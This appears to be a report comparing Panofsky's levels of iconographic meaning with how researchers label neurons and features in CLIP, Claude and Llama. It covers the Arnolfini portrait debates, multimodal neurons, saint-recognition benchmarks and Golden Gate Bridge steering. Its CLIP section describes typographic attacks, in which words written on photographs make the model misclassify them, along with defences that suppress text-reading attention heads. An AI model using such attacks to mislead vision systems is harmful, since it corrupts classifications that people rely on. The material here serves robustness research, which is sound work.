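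| Reading | Proposed or supported by | Joined hands | Raised hand | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wedding | Panofsky | the act of marrying | oath | he uses the wrong hand, and the supposed bride married in 1447 |
| Betrothal | Hall | a promise to marry | oath | the closest parallel illustrates a story about a wedding |
| Morganatic marriage | Binstock | a bride of lower rank | oath | even the supposed bride's surname is unknown |
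| Couple receiving visitors | Campbell | unexplained | greeting | it accounts for only one of the gestures |

Some of Panofsky's claims have lasted. The London panel is almost certainly the one in the Habsburg inventories, so the man is probably an Arnolfini. Panofsky was also right that the inscription means van Eyck was there. Other scholars had translated it as "this was Jan van Eyck" and taken the couple for the painter and his wife. Panofsky's claims that the painting was a marriage certificate and that everything in the room is a symbol have not lasted.

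The best evidence of a deliberate religious meaning in the portrait comes from the mirror's frame, which the 1934 article hardly discusses. Tiny roundels on the frame show scenes from the Passion of Christ, his descent into Hell and the Resurrection. Van Eyck first drew a larger, eight-sided mirror. Koster argued that the painter changed the shape to fit in two more scenes and complete the story, and Binstock finds this convincing. The scenes are conventional, so they don't need decoding, and the change to the drawing suggests that van Eyck cared about them.

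### Gombrich and the statue of Eros

The Arnolfini dispute concerns one picture, but several critics have objected to the method itself. Ernst Gombrich's essay "Aims and Limits of Iconology" (1972) begins with the winged archer on top of the fountain in London's Piccadilly Circus. Everybody calls him Eros, and by convention they are right, since wings and a bow identify the god of love. Someone with only a handbook of symbols might connect him with the nearby theatres and nightlife and conclude that the fountain celebrates erotic love.

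In fact it is a memorial to the Earl of Shaftesbury, a philanthropist who campaigned against child labour. Alfred Gilbert designed it, and it went up in 1893. The memorial committee wanted a monument to Christian charity, and Gilbert said the figure represented love that shows kindness to everyone alike. According to an old story, the bow points downwards as a pun on the earl's name, because the archer is burying his shaft. The neatness of the pun is not evidence that Gilbert intended it.

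In the terms of this report, the surface meaning is a youth with wings and a bow, the conventional meaning is Eros, and the contextual meaning is charity. Gombrich concluded from such cases that symbols do not have fixed meanings that an interpreter can look up in a dictionary. He thought the interpreter should first ask what genre a work belongs to, because a memorial fountain, an altarpiece and a portrait have different purposes, which limit what an image in them is likely to mean. He also followed the literary scholar E. D. Hirsch in holding that the meaning of a work is what its maker intended. Hirsch called whatever else a work comes to mean to later readers its "significance".

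The charge about dictionaries applies to Panofsky in one place. For the dog and the candle he cites, among other sources, Cesare Ripa's *Iconologia*, a handbook first published in 1593, about 160 years after the portrait. In the same article he explains that people of Ripa's time misread the word "Fides" because they were so used to allegories. But he didn't believe that symbols had fixed meanings. In a footnote, he calls medieval symbols "almost always 'ambivalent'" and points out that a snake can mean evil or prudence.

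He can fairly answer that he did begin with genre, since he compared the portrait with pictures of weddings and with tomb slabs of married couples before he turned to the candle. But no earlier picture combined a full-length portrait of two private people with a room like this one, so the genre could not decide the matter. Hall follows another remark by Gombrich, that iconography should start with institutions rather than symbols, and gets further by studying marriage law.

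Limiting meaning to intention excludes Panofsky's third level, unintended meaning, without showing that anything is wrong with it. A historian can reasonably ask what the Shaftesbury memorial reveals about Victorian London. But the claim that van Eyck disguised symbols as furniture is about what he did on purpose, so Gombrich's demand for evidence of intention is fair.

### Pictures that describe

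Svetlana Alpers raised another objection in *The Art of Describing* (1983). She argued that art historians had developed their methods for Italian paintings that tell stories, then applied them to seventeenth-century Dutch pictures as if those too were based on texts. She connected Dutch painting with maps, lenses and the study of sight. In her view, a picture's purpose can be to record carefully how the world looks, without any hidden moral.

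Van Eyck worked two centuries earlier, but the objection applies to him as well. Binstock quotes the earliest surviving comment on his art, written in 1458 about a lost painting. The writer admired the painting's description, saying that nothing in it was more wonderful than a mirror that reflected the scene like a real one.

In 1934 Panofsky asked whether van Eyck's interior anticipates art for art's sake or continues the medieval habit of giving visible things an allegorical meaning. He replied that this was "no true alternative", because van Eyck had absorbed the symbols completely into reality. This is an attractive account of the picture's atmosphere but a weak argument, since any object would confirm it, whether it looked symbolic or perfectly ordinary. The tests of 1953 give him a better defence. An interpreter who applies them strictly will treat an object as simple description if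 it belongs to no tradition of symbols and no text of the period explains it.

### Pictures as texts

In *Devant l'image* (1990), Georges Didi-Huberman objects to the confidence with which iconology turns images into something to read. One of his examples is an Annunciation that Fra Angelico painted on the wall of a monk's cell in Florence. It has few of the usual details, so an iconographer can soon list them and move on. Much of it is bare white, which affects viewers but does not stand for anything else. Didi-Huberman wants art historians to admit how much of an image they cannot translate, a position that Holly describes in *Iconology's Shadow* (2021) as "a way of not-knowing".

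Holly, who wrote an intellectual biography of Panofsky, says that his third level has both enchanted and bewildered her for decades. He wrote that a work is a symptom of "something else", and she wants to know what that is. She contrasts him with phenomenologists, philosophers who start from experience as people live it. Panofsky relates a painting to the world that produced it, whereas Hans-Georg Gadamer holds that viewers encounter even an old painting in the present, and that it is naive to begin by asking what it represents. Holly imagines the two men arguing in court before a jury that cannot reach a verdict, though she thinks recent art history has leaned towards the phenomenologists.

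She concedes that Panofsky put "objective" in quotation marks when he wrote about judging the quality of works, and that he thought only someone who abandons himself wholly to an object will experience it aesthetically. He also wrote that historical research without such experience is "blind and empty". His Arnolfini article reflects this view, since it praises van Eyck for sparing the viewer "a mass of complicated hieroglyphs". Panofsky can also be defended more simply, because how the portrait affects someone today and what the man's raised hand meant in 1434 are different questions, and attentive looking cannot answer the second without documents.

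### Can the levels be separated?

Other critics doubt that Panofsky's first level exists. The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in *Languages of Art* (1968) that there is no innocent eye, because what people see depends on what they have learned to see. If he is right, interpreters never have a neutral description to start from.

In 1700 a clerk listing the Spanish royal collection described the Arnolfini portrait as showing a pregnant German lady who seemed to be getting married at night. The candle presumably suggested the night, and the shape of the dress suggested the pregnancy. But Hall points out that van Eyck gave Saint Catherine, a virgin, the same figure, and a National Gallery text that Luminous-Lint's *The Arnolfini Portrait* copied in 2015 says the woman is only holding up her skirt in the contemporary fashion. Calling the room a bedroom is just as risky. Even the choice of verb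 affects the interpretation, since saying that the man "takes" her hand suggests a wedding, while "touches" suggests a betrothal.

Panofsky could accept nearly all of this. He had warned that the three operations merge in practice, and he proposed historical correctives because plain description can go wrong. The levels are most defensible as different kinds of claim that need different evidence, even if a viewer takes them in all at once. Scholars of the portrait, for example, disagree about oaths and greetings, but they all agree that a left hand is holding a right one, and each of them has to explain it. A description that depends on convention can still be useful, as long as both sides accept it.

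### What went wrong

These disputes involve three errors that anyone who names a network feature can also make. One is to assign a meaning only because it is possible. In 1990 Craig Harbison interpreted the portrait as a kind of fertility charm and gave a sexual meaning to the dog, the bed, the shoes, the fruit and the candle, though he allowed that the same objects might have a pious one. Hall complains that such readings can never be verified. Panofsky similarly took the washbasin in the Mérode Altarpiece as a symbol of the Virgin's purity, but a German woodcut of about 1475 includes the same sort of basin and towel, along with a bed and cooking pots, among the things a couple will need for their new household.

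Another error is to assume that a symbol means the same thing wherever it appears. Panofsky avoided this error when he wrote that a similar little dog, which van Eyck had painted beside a naked woman taking a bath, obviously had nothing to do with marital faith. Many later writers have nevertheless read almost any dog near a woman as a symbol of fidelity. Koster and Panofsky both cite dogs carved on tombs, but Koster takes them as guides to the afterlife, so the dog in the portrait has been used to support both an interpretation about marriage and one about death.

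The last error is to assume that the maker intended a meaning that comes from the interpreter's own learning. Linda Seidel explained the portrait by a custom that a couple had to consummate their marriage before the husband could collect the dowry. Hall replies that the custom grew out of a public dowry fund in Florence, which could have paid out at most two dowries by 1434. Hall adds that the Arnolfini came from Lucca, which was then at war with Florence.

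The mirror is a harder case, because some of the evidence for Panofsky's reading comes from van Eyck's own work. Van Eyck inscribed three of his Madonnas with a biblical verse about the "spotless mirror of God's majesty", so Panofsky had some reason to connect the mirror in the portrait with Mary's purity. But as van Eyck used the verse, Mary is a mirror because she reflects God. According to Hall, the spotless mirror became an emblem of her freedom from sin only in the early sixteenth century, some seventy years after van Eyck painted the portrait.

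## The Spider-Man and Jesus Christ neurons in CLIP

In January 2021, OpenAI announced CLIP, a network trained on a huge number of pictures from the internet and the text that accompanied them. Two months later, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) reported in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* that single neurons in CLIP respond to the same subject in photographs, drawings and writing. They gave these neurons names such as "Spider-Man" and "Jesus Christ", which sound like claims about conventional meaning in Panofsky's sense.

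### Learning from captions

CLIP consists of two networks. An image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, and a text encoder turns a caption into a list of the same length. At each step of training, a program takes a batch of pictures with their captions and adjusts both encoders so that every picture's list moves closer to that of its own caption and further from the others. Write *s*ᵢⱼ for the similarity between picture *i* and caption *j*. In a batch of *N*, the loss for picture *i* is:

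Lᵢ = −log( exp(sᵢᵢ) / [exp(sᵢ₁) + exp(sᵢ₂) + … + exp(sᵢN)] )

The fraction is the probability that CLIP gives to the right caption. Each caption has a corresponding term for finding its picture, and training minimizes the total.

Suppose a batch contains a painting of a man with arrows in his body, captioned "Saint Sebastian", a painting of a man with keys, captioned "Saint Peter", and a photograph captioned "our new kitchen". If the encoder detects only that the first picture is a painting of a man, both saints' captions fit it equally well, and the loss for that picture cannot fall below log 2, or about 0.69. If the encoder also connects arrows with Sebastian, the similarities might be 5 for the right caption and 1 for each of the others, and the loss would be about 0.04.

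CLIP could learn about attributes without being taught them, because the formula rewards any connection between a picture and what people tend to write beside it, and people rarely write "man with arrows" instead of a name. Goh and colleagues make the same point with photographs of stadiums, where writing a proper caption requires recognising the sport and perhaps the players. The formula also rewards connections that have nothing to do with what a picture shows, such as a word printed on a box or a prejudice that many captions share.

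CLIP can classify pictures into categories it was never specifically trained on, which is called zero-shot classification. A user writes a short text for each category, such as "an image of a cat", and CLIP picks the text most similar to the picture.

### What the two neurons respond to

Goh and colleagues studied the last layer of the image encoder in four versions of CLIP. For each neuron, they collected the pictures in a dataset that activated it most. They also used feature visualisation, in which a program adjusts an artificial picture to activate the neuron as strongly as possible. They then made pictures of English words and recorded which ones activated the neuron. They did not use the text encoder, so a neuron that responds to a word is responding to a picture of the word.

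The Spider-Man neuron responds to people in the costume, drawings of the character, the word "spider" and real spiders. It also responds to Peter Parker, the man behind the mask, and to heroes and villains from half a century of Spider-Man comics and films. By contrast, a neuron for people in an older image classifier responded to photographed faces but hardly at all to drawn faces or text. Goh and colleagues compare the Spider-Man neuron to one that neuroscientists found in a human brain, which responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, sketches of her and her written name.

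The Spider-Man neuron responds to a costume, a comic and the word "spider", and no surface label covers all three. "Spider-Man" isn't accurate either, because the neuron also responds to spiders when the character is absent. A spider is only a cue for Spider-Man, and nobody takes a garden spider to stand for him. "Spiders and Spider-Man" would be a more accurate label.

The Jesus Christ neuron responds to crosses, crowns of thorns, paintings of Jesus and his written name, and its feature visualisation shows a baby in the arms of the Virgin Mary. An art historian would also treat most of these as good evidence that an image depicts Jesus. But John the Baptist also carries a cross in many paintings, and Jerome and Mary Magdalene often have a crucifix. A crossed test would include the Baptist alone with his cross, and Jesus as an ordinary guest at a table with no cross or crown. If the neuron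 were active for the Baptist but inactive for Jesus as a guest, "Christian symbols" would be a better label than "Jesus Christ".

Spelling can also connect subjects that have no cultural connection. Goh and colleagues found one neuron that responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, and an angel neuron that also responds to the words "Los Angeles" and to California on a map. They call such neurons "conjoined" and suggest that a superficial overlap in one form, such as the written names, may lead a neuron to respond to other forms of both subjects, though they have not ruled out coincidence. The word "spider" may similarly have helped connect spiders and Spider-Man.

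OpenAI's researchers checked a sample of 50 neurons from the layer to find out how typical their examples were. They judged 76 per cent of them interpretable, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 64 to 88. Another 18 per cent responded to several unrelated things, each of which made sense, and the researchers could not interpret the remaining 6 per cent. They were judging whether a sensible name exists, so the figures do not show how many of the names would pass a crossed test. CLIP can also have information on a subject even if no neuron for it has been found. OpenAI reported that the model could often recognise photographs of San Francisco, although nobody had found a San Francisco neuron.

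### Why "topic" is a better word than "concept"

Goh and colleagues tested the label of the Donald Trump neuron much more thoroughly. They found such a neuron in every CLIP model they looked at. They collected about 650 pictures with activations ranging from strongly negative to strongly positive, and a person sorted the pictures into categories without seeing the activations. Of the pictures that activated the neuron by more than 30 standard deviations, over 90 per cent were related to Trump. Pictures of people who had worked closely with him, such as Mike Pence and Steve Bannon, activated it less strongly. Some of the most negative activations came from pictures of Martin Luther King Jr., rainbow flags, the rapper Eminem and the video game Fortnite.

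Only a few of the 650 pictures concerned black or gay rights, so Goh and colleagues searched the web for each term and took the top ten pictures without looking at their activations. These pictures reliably gave values of roughly −3 to −6 standard deviations. This is good practice, because it tests a pattern on pictures other than those in which it was first noticed. They also note that their graphs show how many strongly activating pictures concern Trump, but not how many pictures of Trump fail to activate the neuron strongly. They therefore measured its response to photographs of various public figures giving speeches. They describe the person as "simply the tallest peak" in the landscape of associations that a neuron like this represents.

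The label that fits a neuron can even depend on how strongly the neuron is activated. Researchers sorted more than 400 pictures for a neuron that responds to East Africa. The strongest activations were for flags, country names and other national symbols, but the medium ones, which are much more common, were mostly for the ethnicity of the people shown. Anyone who looked only at the pictures with the strongest activations would label the neuron with a region and miss what it usually responds to.

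Neuroscientists have called similar cells in the brain "concept neurons". Goh and colleagues decided against the term because it "might encourage people to overinterpret these artificial neurons". They prefer to think of the CLIP neurons as a visual version of topic features, which in a language model are active for any text on a certain subject. This is sensible because a topic can include Spider-Man, his enemies and ordinary spiders without implying that they are the same thing or that one stands for another.

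"Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks" is just as careful about CLIP's emotion neurons. It describes a happiness neuron that responds to smiles and to words like "joy", but warns that such neurons respond to cues and do not necessarily track what anyone in the picture feels. People smile for photographers whether they are happy or not. So "happiness" is defensible as a conventional label, since a smile is usually taken to show happiness, but not as a contextual one.

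### The terrorism/Islam neuron

One neuron responds to pictures of the words "Terrorism", "Attack", "Horror" and "Afraid", but also to "Islam", "Allah" and "Muslim". To check that this was not a quirk of a single neuron, Goh and colleagues compared CLIP's whole response to different written words. CLIP responds similarly to any two pictures of black text on a white background, so the raw similarity of about 0.98 between "Terrorism" and "Muslim" means very little. After they subtracted the average response to 10,000 English words, "Terrorist" and "Muslims" still had a similarity of 0.52, the highest they observed between "Terrorist" and any word that does not contain "terror". OpenAI also described a "Middle East" neuron associated with terrorism and an "immigration" neuron that responds to Latin America.

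The network's association of Islam with terrorism is symptomatic meaning, since few of the caption writers can have intended it, and OpenAI certainly did not. It presumably reflects which subjects English-language websites, especially news sites, tend to mention together, rather than a convention like the use of keys to stand for Saint Peter.

A symptomatic label should therefore specify whose associations it describes. For example, Goh and colleagues found that the neurons that respond to Russia on a map also respond strongly, in combination, to Pepe the Frog, a cartoon character that American white nationalists adopted and that Russia allegedly promoted. Russians would probably not see the frog as a symbol of their country, so the researchers suggest that CLIP represents Russia "as understood by the US". To confirm such a label, researchers would have to look at the training captions, much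 as Panofsky wanted historians to compare a work with other documents of its period. The associations also depend on when the data was collected. Goh and colleagues think that data from 2016, instead of 2019, would probably have produced a Hillary Clinton neuron as well as one for Trump.

### A meerkat labelled "iPod"

Many neurons in CLIP respond both to a thing and to its written name, so Goh and colleagues tested whether writing on a picture could make CLIP misclassify it. When they put the word "iPod" on a photograph of a meerkat eight times, CLIP gave "iPod" a probability of 95.5 per cent and "meerkat" 0.2 per cent. A handwritten label on an apple could have a similar effect. They called this a typographic attack.

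They then tried each of several attacks on 1,000 photographs, covering about 7 or 8 per cent of every picture with text. CLIP classified the photographs as waste containers 95 per cent of the time when the text was "trash", as Siamese cats 47 per cent of the time when it was "meow", and as piggy banks 36 per cent of the time when it was "$$$". None of these texts is the name of the category it triggers, so CLIP is doing more than matching letters to a list of names. It must have learned to associate dollar signs with money and money with piggy banks.

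A typographic attack is a kind of crossed test, because it presents the word without the thing, and its success shows that the two share a pathway at some point. When the finance neuron is highly active, its activation alone can't be used to tell whether the cause was a piggy bank or a row of dollar signs, and a classifier that relies on it will confuse them. The label "finance" is still accurate as the name of a topic, but not as a claim that the picture shows a piggy bank. OpenAI warned that responding to literal and iconic forms alike could be a "double-edged sword".

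CLIP's reliance on text is reasonable, though. *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP* (Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau, 2022) points out that the text on products and signs in ordinary photographs often names the thing beside it. Similarly, medieval painters wrote saints' names under their figures, and an art historian would be wrong to ignore the inscriptions. In both cases the words are useful cues, but they mislead when someone puts them on the wrong object.

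### Separating words from things

CLIP may not process words and things together from the start, even though a neuron late in the network responds to both. Materzyńska and colleagues first used only CLIP's image encoder to match photographs with pictures of words, such as a photograph of a playground with a picture of the word "playground". It was right 15.6 per cent of the time on a dataset of places and 10.6 per cent on ImageNet, a standard dataset of labelled photographs. These scores are low, but guessing would have given less than 1 per cent.

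They then had the complete model match pictures of text with the same text typed in, choosing among 20,000 strings. It correctly matched 76 per cent of real words and 62 per cent of random strings such as "vfnpcd". The random strings have no meaning, and most had probably never appeared in CLIP's training photographs, so CLIP can register spelling without meaning.

To separate the two, they trained projections, which keep some directions in CLIP's list of 512 numbers and discard the rest. A projection to 64 dimensions was the best at keeping spelling. Another, which they called "forget to spell", had 256 dimensions and was meant to keep everything except spelling. They tested it on 180 photographs of objects with misleading words attached. CLIP identified 49.4 per cent of the objects without the projection and 77.2 per cent with it. But on ordinary ImageNet photographs, accuracy fell from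 56.7 to 50.4 per cent, so the projection must have removed some useful information along with the spelling.

In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for where in CLIP information about written text enters the processing of a picture. They used versions of CLIP whose image encoder is a transformer, which cuts a picture into small patches and processes them in layers. Each layer has several attention heads, which copy information between patches and into a separate summary of the whole picture that CLIP uses for classification. At every layer, they trained simple classifiers to identify, from the summary, the object in the picture and the word someone had added to it. Accuracy for the object rose gradually through the layers, while accuracy for the word was low in the early layers and then rose abruptly in the second half of the network, to over 99 per cent at the end.

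The rise came just after a few heads that directed an unusually large share of their attention to text. The researchers switched off these heads' contributions to the summary one by one, stopping before accuracy on normal pictures dropped by 1 percentage point. They switched off at most about a tenth of the heads. On ImageNet pictures with added words, accuracy rose by 17 to 22 points, depending on the model.

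On closer inspection, one of the heads also responded to some of the supposedly text-free photographs. Many of those photographs contained watermarks or copyright notices. This is good evidence for the surface label "text in the picture", because the head responded to text that nobody had added for the experiment.

Their method protects only the summary, but many larger models that answer questions about pictures also use CLIP's information about individual patches. In *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, published in July, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) dealt with this by switching off text-reading heads for all patches. Several such models then answered questions about pictures with misleading text more accurately.

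In November the same group published a more detailed study. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, trained a relative of the sparse autoencoder on the last fifth of CLIP's layers. It has a separate encoder for every attention head, so that each feature belongs to one head. They then gave each feature two scores, neither of which requires anyone to label the pictures:

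- The Clarity Score is the average similarity between the pictures that activate the feature. Pictures of mallards are alike, so a mallard feature scores high. A feature for lettering like "Tamron" and "Tabor" brings together pictures that otherwise have little in common, so it scores low.
- The normalised Text Attribution Score uses pictures to which the researchers have added text in a known place. If *T* is the average contribution to the feature from patches with text, and *T*′ is the average from the other patches, the score is T / (T + T′). A feature that depends only on text scores 1, and one that ignores it scores 0.

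Liu and colleagues averaged the scores for each head. They called heads at one extreme lexical and those at the other semantic, and left the rest unassigned. Then they stopped the lexical heads from passing information about patches to the summary. The table gives the percentage of objects that CLIP identified correctly, averaged over five models.

| Heads suppressed | Normal photographs | RTA-100 | Photographs from Materzyńska and colleagues | PAINT | ImageNet with words added by an image editor |
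|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5 | 55.1 | 45.6 | 55.1 | 57.7 |
| Chosen by the method of Hufe and colleagues | 81.3 | 66.1 | 63.7 | 70.9 | 71.4 |
| Chosen by Clarity Score | 80.5 | 69.9 | 82.4 | 70.9 | 75.3 |
| Chosen by Text Attribution Score | 81.1 | 70.8 | 75.8 | 71.6 | 76.7 |

The largest gain for any one model on any one test was 46.9 points. Another version suppresses a lexical head only when its output is much stronger than it usually is on text-free pictures. This protects slightly less but does less harm to normal classification. For the largest model, the loss on normal photographs shrank from 2.9 points to 0.4.

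Two other results support the label "lexical". The Text Attribution Score works quite differently from the Clarity Score but largely agrees with it in the late layers, and suppressing the heads has the effect we would expect if the label were right. This support matters because the Clarity Score could be circular, since it uses CLIP to measure how alike the pictures are, and CLIP is the model that the text confuses. The label "semantic" needs more caution. The semantic features that Liu and colleagues show respond to visible things such as mallards and film cameras, which anyone could identify by looking. This is still the first level in Panofsky's scheme. Liu and colleagues separate the shapes of letters from the shapes of objects, so a head can be "semantic" in their sense without representing any convention.

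### Can the models name saints?

Christian art is a good subject for testing conventions, because painters and cataloguers have used the same attributes for centuries. *Benchmarking Vision-Language and Multimodal Large Language Models* (Spinaci, Klic and Colavizza, 2025) gave models pictures of saints and ten names to choose from. The test used 1,864 paintings from the ArtDL research dataset, 863 pictures from an ICONCLASS test set, and 718 paintings from Wikidata.

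They tested several versions of CLIP and of SigLIP, a newer model with the same two-encoder design, as well as language models that accept pictures, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the first test the models received only the saints' names; in the second, ICONCLASS descriptions, which often list attributes; and in the third, names and five labelled example pictures. For CLIP and SigLIP, the researchers used the examples to retrain the last layer. The baseline is an older kind of image classifier trained specifically on saints. Each cell gives the percentage correct in the three tests, in order. The last column shows how often, out of 36 pairs, a model gave the same answer for two copies of the same picture from different datasets.

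| Model | ArtDL | ICONCLASS | Wikidata | Same answer for both copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (largest) | 30.6 / 44.3 / 31.7 | 40.0 / 35.4 / 42.8 | 56.8 / 56.6 / 55.5 | 20 / 31 / 26 |
| SigLIP (largest) | 53.9 / 70.6 / 56.4 | 59.5 / 53.2 / 60.9 | 66.3 / 59.6 / 64.9 | 20 / 28 / 22 |
| GPT-4o | 86.0 / 87.5 / 86.5 | 75.3 / 75.4 / 73.5 | 45.8 / 45.3 / 45.3 | 9 / 10 / 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90.5 / 90.2 / 86.6 | 83.3 / 84.8 / 84.6 | 45.9 / 45.3 / 47.1 | 12 / 12 / 12 |
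| Baseline | 84.4 | 40.5 | 44.0 | – |

On ArtDL, Gemini 2.5 Pro outperforms a classifier trained for the task, and adding descriptions of the attributes does not improve its results. Gemini may have already learned the attributes, but the last column makes this explanation less convincing. Gemini identified Saint Peter correctly in the ArtDL copy of one painting but as John the Baptist in the Wikidata copy. In another painting, it identified Jerome as Catherine.

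If Gemini's answers for the two copies were independent, its overall accuracy on ArtDL and Wikidata would lead us to expect both to be right in about 41 per cent of pairs, or 15 out of 36. It gave the same answer for only 12 pairs, so its answers for the two copies matched no more often than they might have for two unrelated paintings of the same saint.

Spinaci and colleagues left the Wikidata pictures at their original size, and they suspect that the language models are sensitive to image size. They also think ArtDL and the ICONCLASS pictures were probably in the models' training data. If so, the models may have got some answers right because they had been trained on the picture with its title. But the Wikidata scores of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro are suspiciously close, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model, also scored about 45 per cent. A common fault in how the pictures reached the models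 would explain this better than the models being equally bad at the task. The models can often produce the right name, but the benchmark cannot establish whether they do so by using attributes such as the keys or the arrows.

Given only names, CLIP classified less than a third of the ArtDL paintings correctly. Descriptions raised this to 44 per cent but lowered its score on ICONCLASS. CLIP had evidently learned some connections between saints and their attributes, but not reliably. We can therefore infer little about how well CLIP represents Saint Dominic from a neuron for Jesus Christ, one of the most frequently depicted people in history.

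### Do they look at the attributes?

Pinciroli Vago, Milani and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing CAM Algorithms for the Identification of Salient Image Features*, investigated this for a classifier trained on ArtDL. They drew boxes around the attributes in 823 paintings, including Jerome's lion, Peter's keys and Sebastian's arrows. They then produced heat maps of the parts of each picture that contributed most to the classifier's answer. The maps often covered the attributes, and sometimes highlighted ones the researchers had not marked, such as an hourglass beside Jerome. In Dominic's habit, the maps highlighted the place where black cloth meets white.

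In Perugino's *Baptism of Christ*, however, the heat map for John the Baptist also covers Jesus. Painters showed John baptising Jesus so often that the classifier uses Jesus as evidence of John, much as DeepDream generated dumbbells with an arm attached. A category for Jesus could have corrected this, but the dataset had none. *Understanding How MLLMs Describe Artworks Using Token Activation Maps* (2026) extends the approach to models that write descriptions, with a separate map for each word.

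A heat map shows where the evidence for an answer is, but not what the answer would have been without it. To find that out, someone would have to replace Peter's keys with Paul's sword and leave his face and robe unchanged. The kind of image editor that Liu and colleagues used to add words to photographs could produce many such pictures. Maffei's painting of Judith with a sword and a dish would be a good unedited example, provided the model had never seen it with its title.

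Newer models still label conventional meanings less accurately than visible things. *Automatic Iconographic Annotation of Medieval Illuminations* (Jolivet, Terriel and Vidal-Gorène, 2026) used 9,735 manuscript pages that experts had indexed with 2,333 terms. It separates descriptive terms, for animals, objects and buildings, from interpretative ones, for identified people, stories and themes. This is close to the distinction between Panofsky's first two levels. The paper's best system of this kind combined Gemini 3 Flash with a smaller model trained on such pages. It scored 0.500 for descriptive terms and 0.397 for interpretative ones, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both wrong and missing terms.

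Even the descriptive score depends partly on a convention, because the indexers usually leave out hands, feet and ordinary clothes, however visible they are. The system therefore had to estimate how likely an indexer was to mention each thing. Many of its interpretative errors were plausible readings of the scene that the experts had not chosen. A classifier built on an image encoder trained without captions put a correct term first for 70 per cent of pages. The system with Gemini did so for 53 per cent, though on a different selection of test pages. The classifier had learned the conventions only from the experts' labels, so a network can attach conventional names to pictures without having read anything about what they mean.

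Naming is also only part of knowing a convention. Yadav, Tilton and colleagues (2025), in *Cultural Evaluations of Vision-Language Models Have a Lot to Learn*, surveyed 35 papers on pictures and culture and found that datasets often test little more than whether a model can name a food, a garment or a ritual. One dataset has questions about what a Filipino rice cake is called and when people sell it, but not about whether it has religious significance. Yadav and colleagues recommend Panofsky's levels, among other frameworks, for writing better questions. They also mention the circle of thumb and forefinger, which means "OK" in the United States and is deeply offensive in Turkey and Brazil. This gesture would make a good crossed test, because a feature for the shape of the hand should respond equally to pictures from all three countries, while one for approval should respond only to the American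 picture.

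## The Golden Gate Bridge and coffee features: what automatic labels leave out

People labelled most of the CLIP neurons by hand, whereas most SAE features have automatic labels. The best-known SAE feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) reported it in Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models.

### A feature for one bridge

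They trained three SAEs on activity from the middle of the model. The largest had about 34 million features, though 65 per cent of them were never active in a sample of ten million tokens. To find a particular feature, the researchers usually gave Claude a short prompt and looked at which features were most active. On the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the top five responded to:

- the Golden Gate Bridge
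- the word "bridge" in several languages
- words in phrases that include "Golden Gate"
- "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, including German ones
- names of landmarks such as Machu Picchu and Times Square

All five labels fit the phrase, so the phrase alone can't show which label belongs to which feature.

To check the first label, Templeton and colleagues took about 1,000 activations of the feature and had another model, Claude 3 Opus, grade them from 0 to 3. A 0 meant the bridge was irrelevant to the whole passage, and a 3 meant the label cleanly described the highlighted text. The strongest activations got high grades, but the grades fell as the activations weakened. The weaker ones included other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and monuments.

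The forum post *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* points out that weak activations are common. By Anthropic's own grades, the text at the median activation is unrelated to the bridge. The post estimates by eye from the published graph that less than 10 per cent of activations are strong enough to justify the name. Templeton and colleagues think that very weak activations mean little and that the largest ones influence the model most.

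A label can be wrong for most of a feature's activations but right for most of its total activity. Suppose a feature is active 1,000 times, 900 of them at a strength of 1 and 100 at a strength of 20, and the label fits only the strong ones. The label is wrong for 90 per cent of the activations but right for 2,000 of the 2,900 units of activity, or 69 per cent. Such a label might be good enough for steering. An alarm that went off whenever the feature was active would be false nine times out of ten, and a higher threshold could miss real cases.

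The feature was also active on the first sentence of the Wikipedia article about the bridge in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek. On average it was more active on these sentences than any other feature was. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the SAE was trained only on text. A photograph and a Chinese sentence have no form in common, so these results rule out a surface label such as "the words 'Golden Gate Bridge'". They support a modest conventional label, for a particular bridge under any of its names.

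But the Wikipedia sentences also mention San Francisco and the Pacific, so "topic" is again a safer word than "concept". A crossed test would need passages that describe the bridge without naming it or the city, and others that use the name for something else, such as a card club. Templeton and colleagues admit that they had more trouble measuring how reliably the feature responds to text that fits the label, partly because such text is hard to produce without bias. None of these results concerns contextual meaning, because nobody varied what a writer was conveying by mentioning the bridge.

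The researchers then fixed the feature at ten times its highest recorded activation, and Claude began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, which accompanied a public demonstration, reported that the steered model's answers began to focus on the bridge. This is good evidence that the feature is causally connected to the topic, because the steering took place in conversations where the feature would otherwise have been inactive. As with the invented hat feature, though, this evidence can't distinguish the bridge from its name or its surroundings.

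Two less famous features in *Scaling Monosemanticity* have better-tested labels. One was active when a programmer had typed "rihgt" for "right" in Python, C or Scheme, but inactive when the same misspelling appeared in walking directions. It was also active when a program tried to divide by zero, which involves no misspelling. This small crossed test supports the label "errors in code" over "typing errors".

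The other feature responds to functions, or named pieces of code, that add numbers. It was active on the name "bar" when the program defined "bar" as adding two numbers, and inactive when "bar" multiplied them. If "bar" called another function, the feature's activity depended on what that other function did, even when an addition appeared elsewhere in the program. "Bar" doesn't conventionally mean adding or multiplying. The programmer gave it a meaning a few lines earlier, so this example comes closest to contextual meaning. But it is an easy case, because programmers state their definitions explicitly and computers always apply them literally.

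### Coffee and coffins

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) had no access to Claude's internal activity, so in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* they tried to replicate the results on Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters. They used public SAEs with about 32,000 features for each of Llama's 32 layers. Another model, o4-mini, had written the feature labels.

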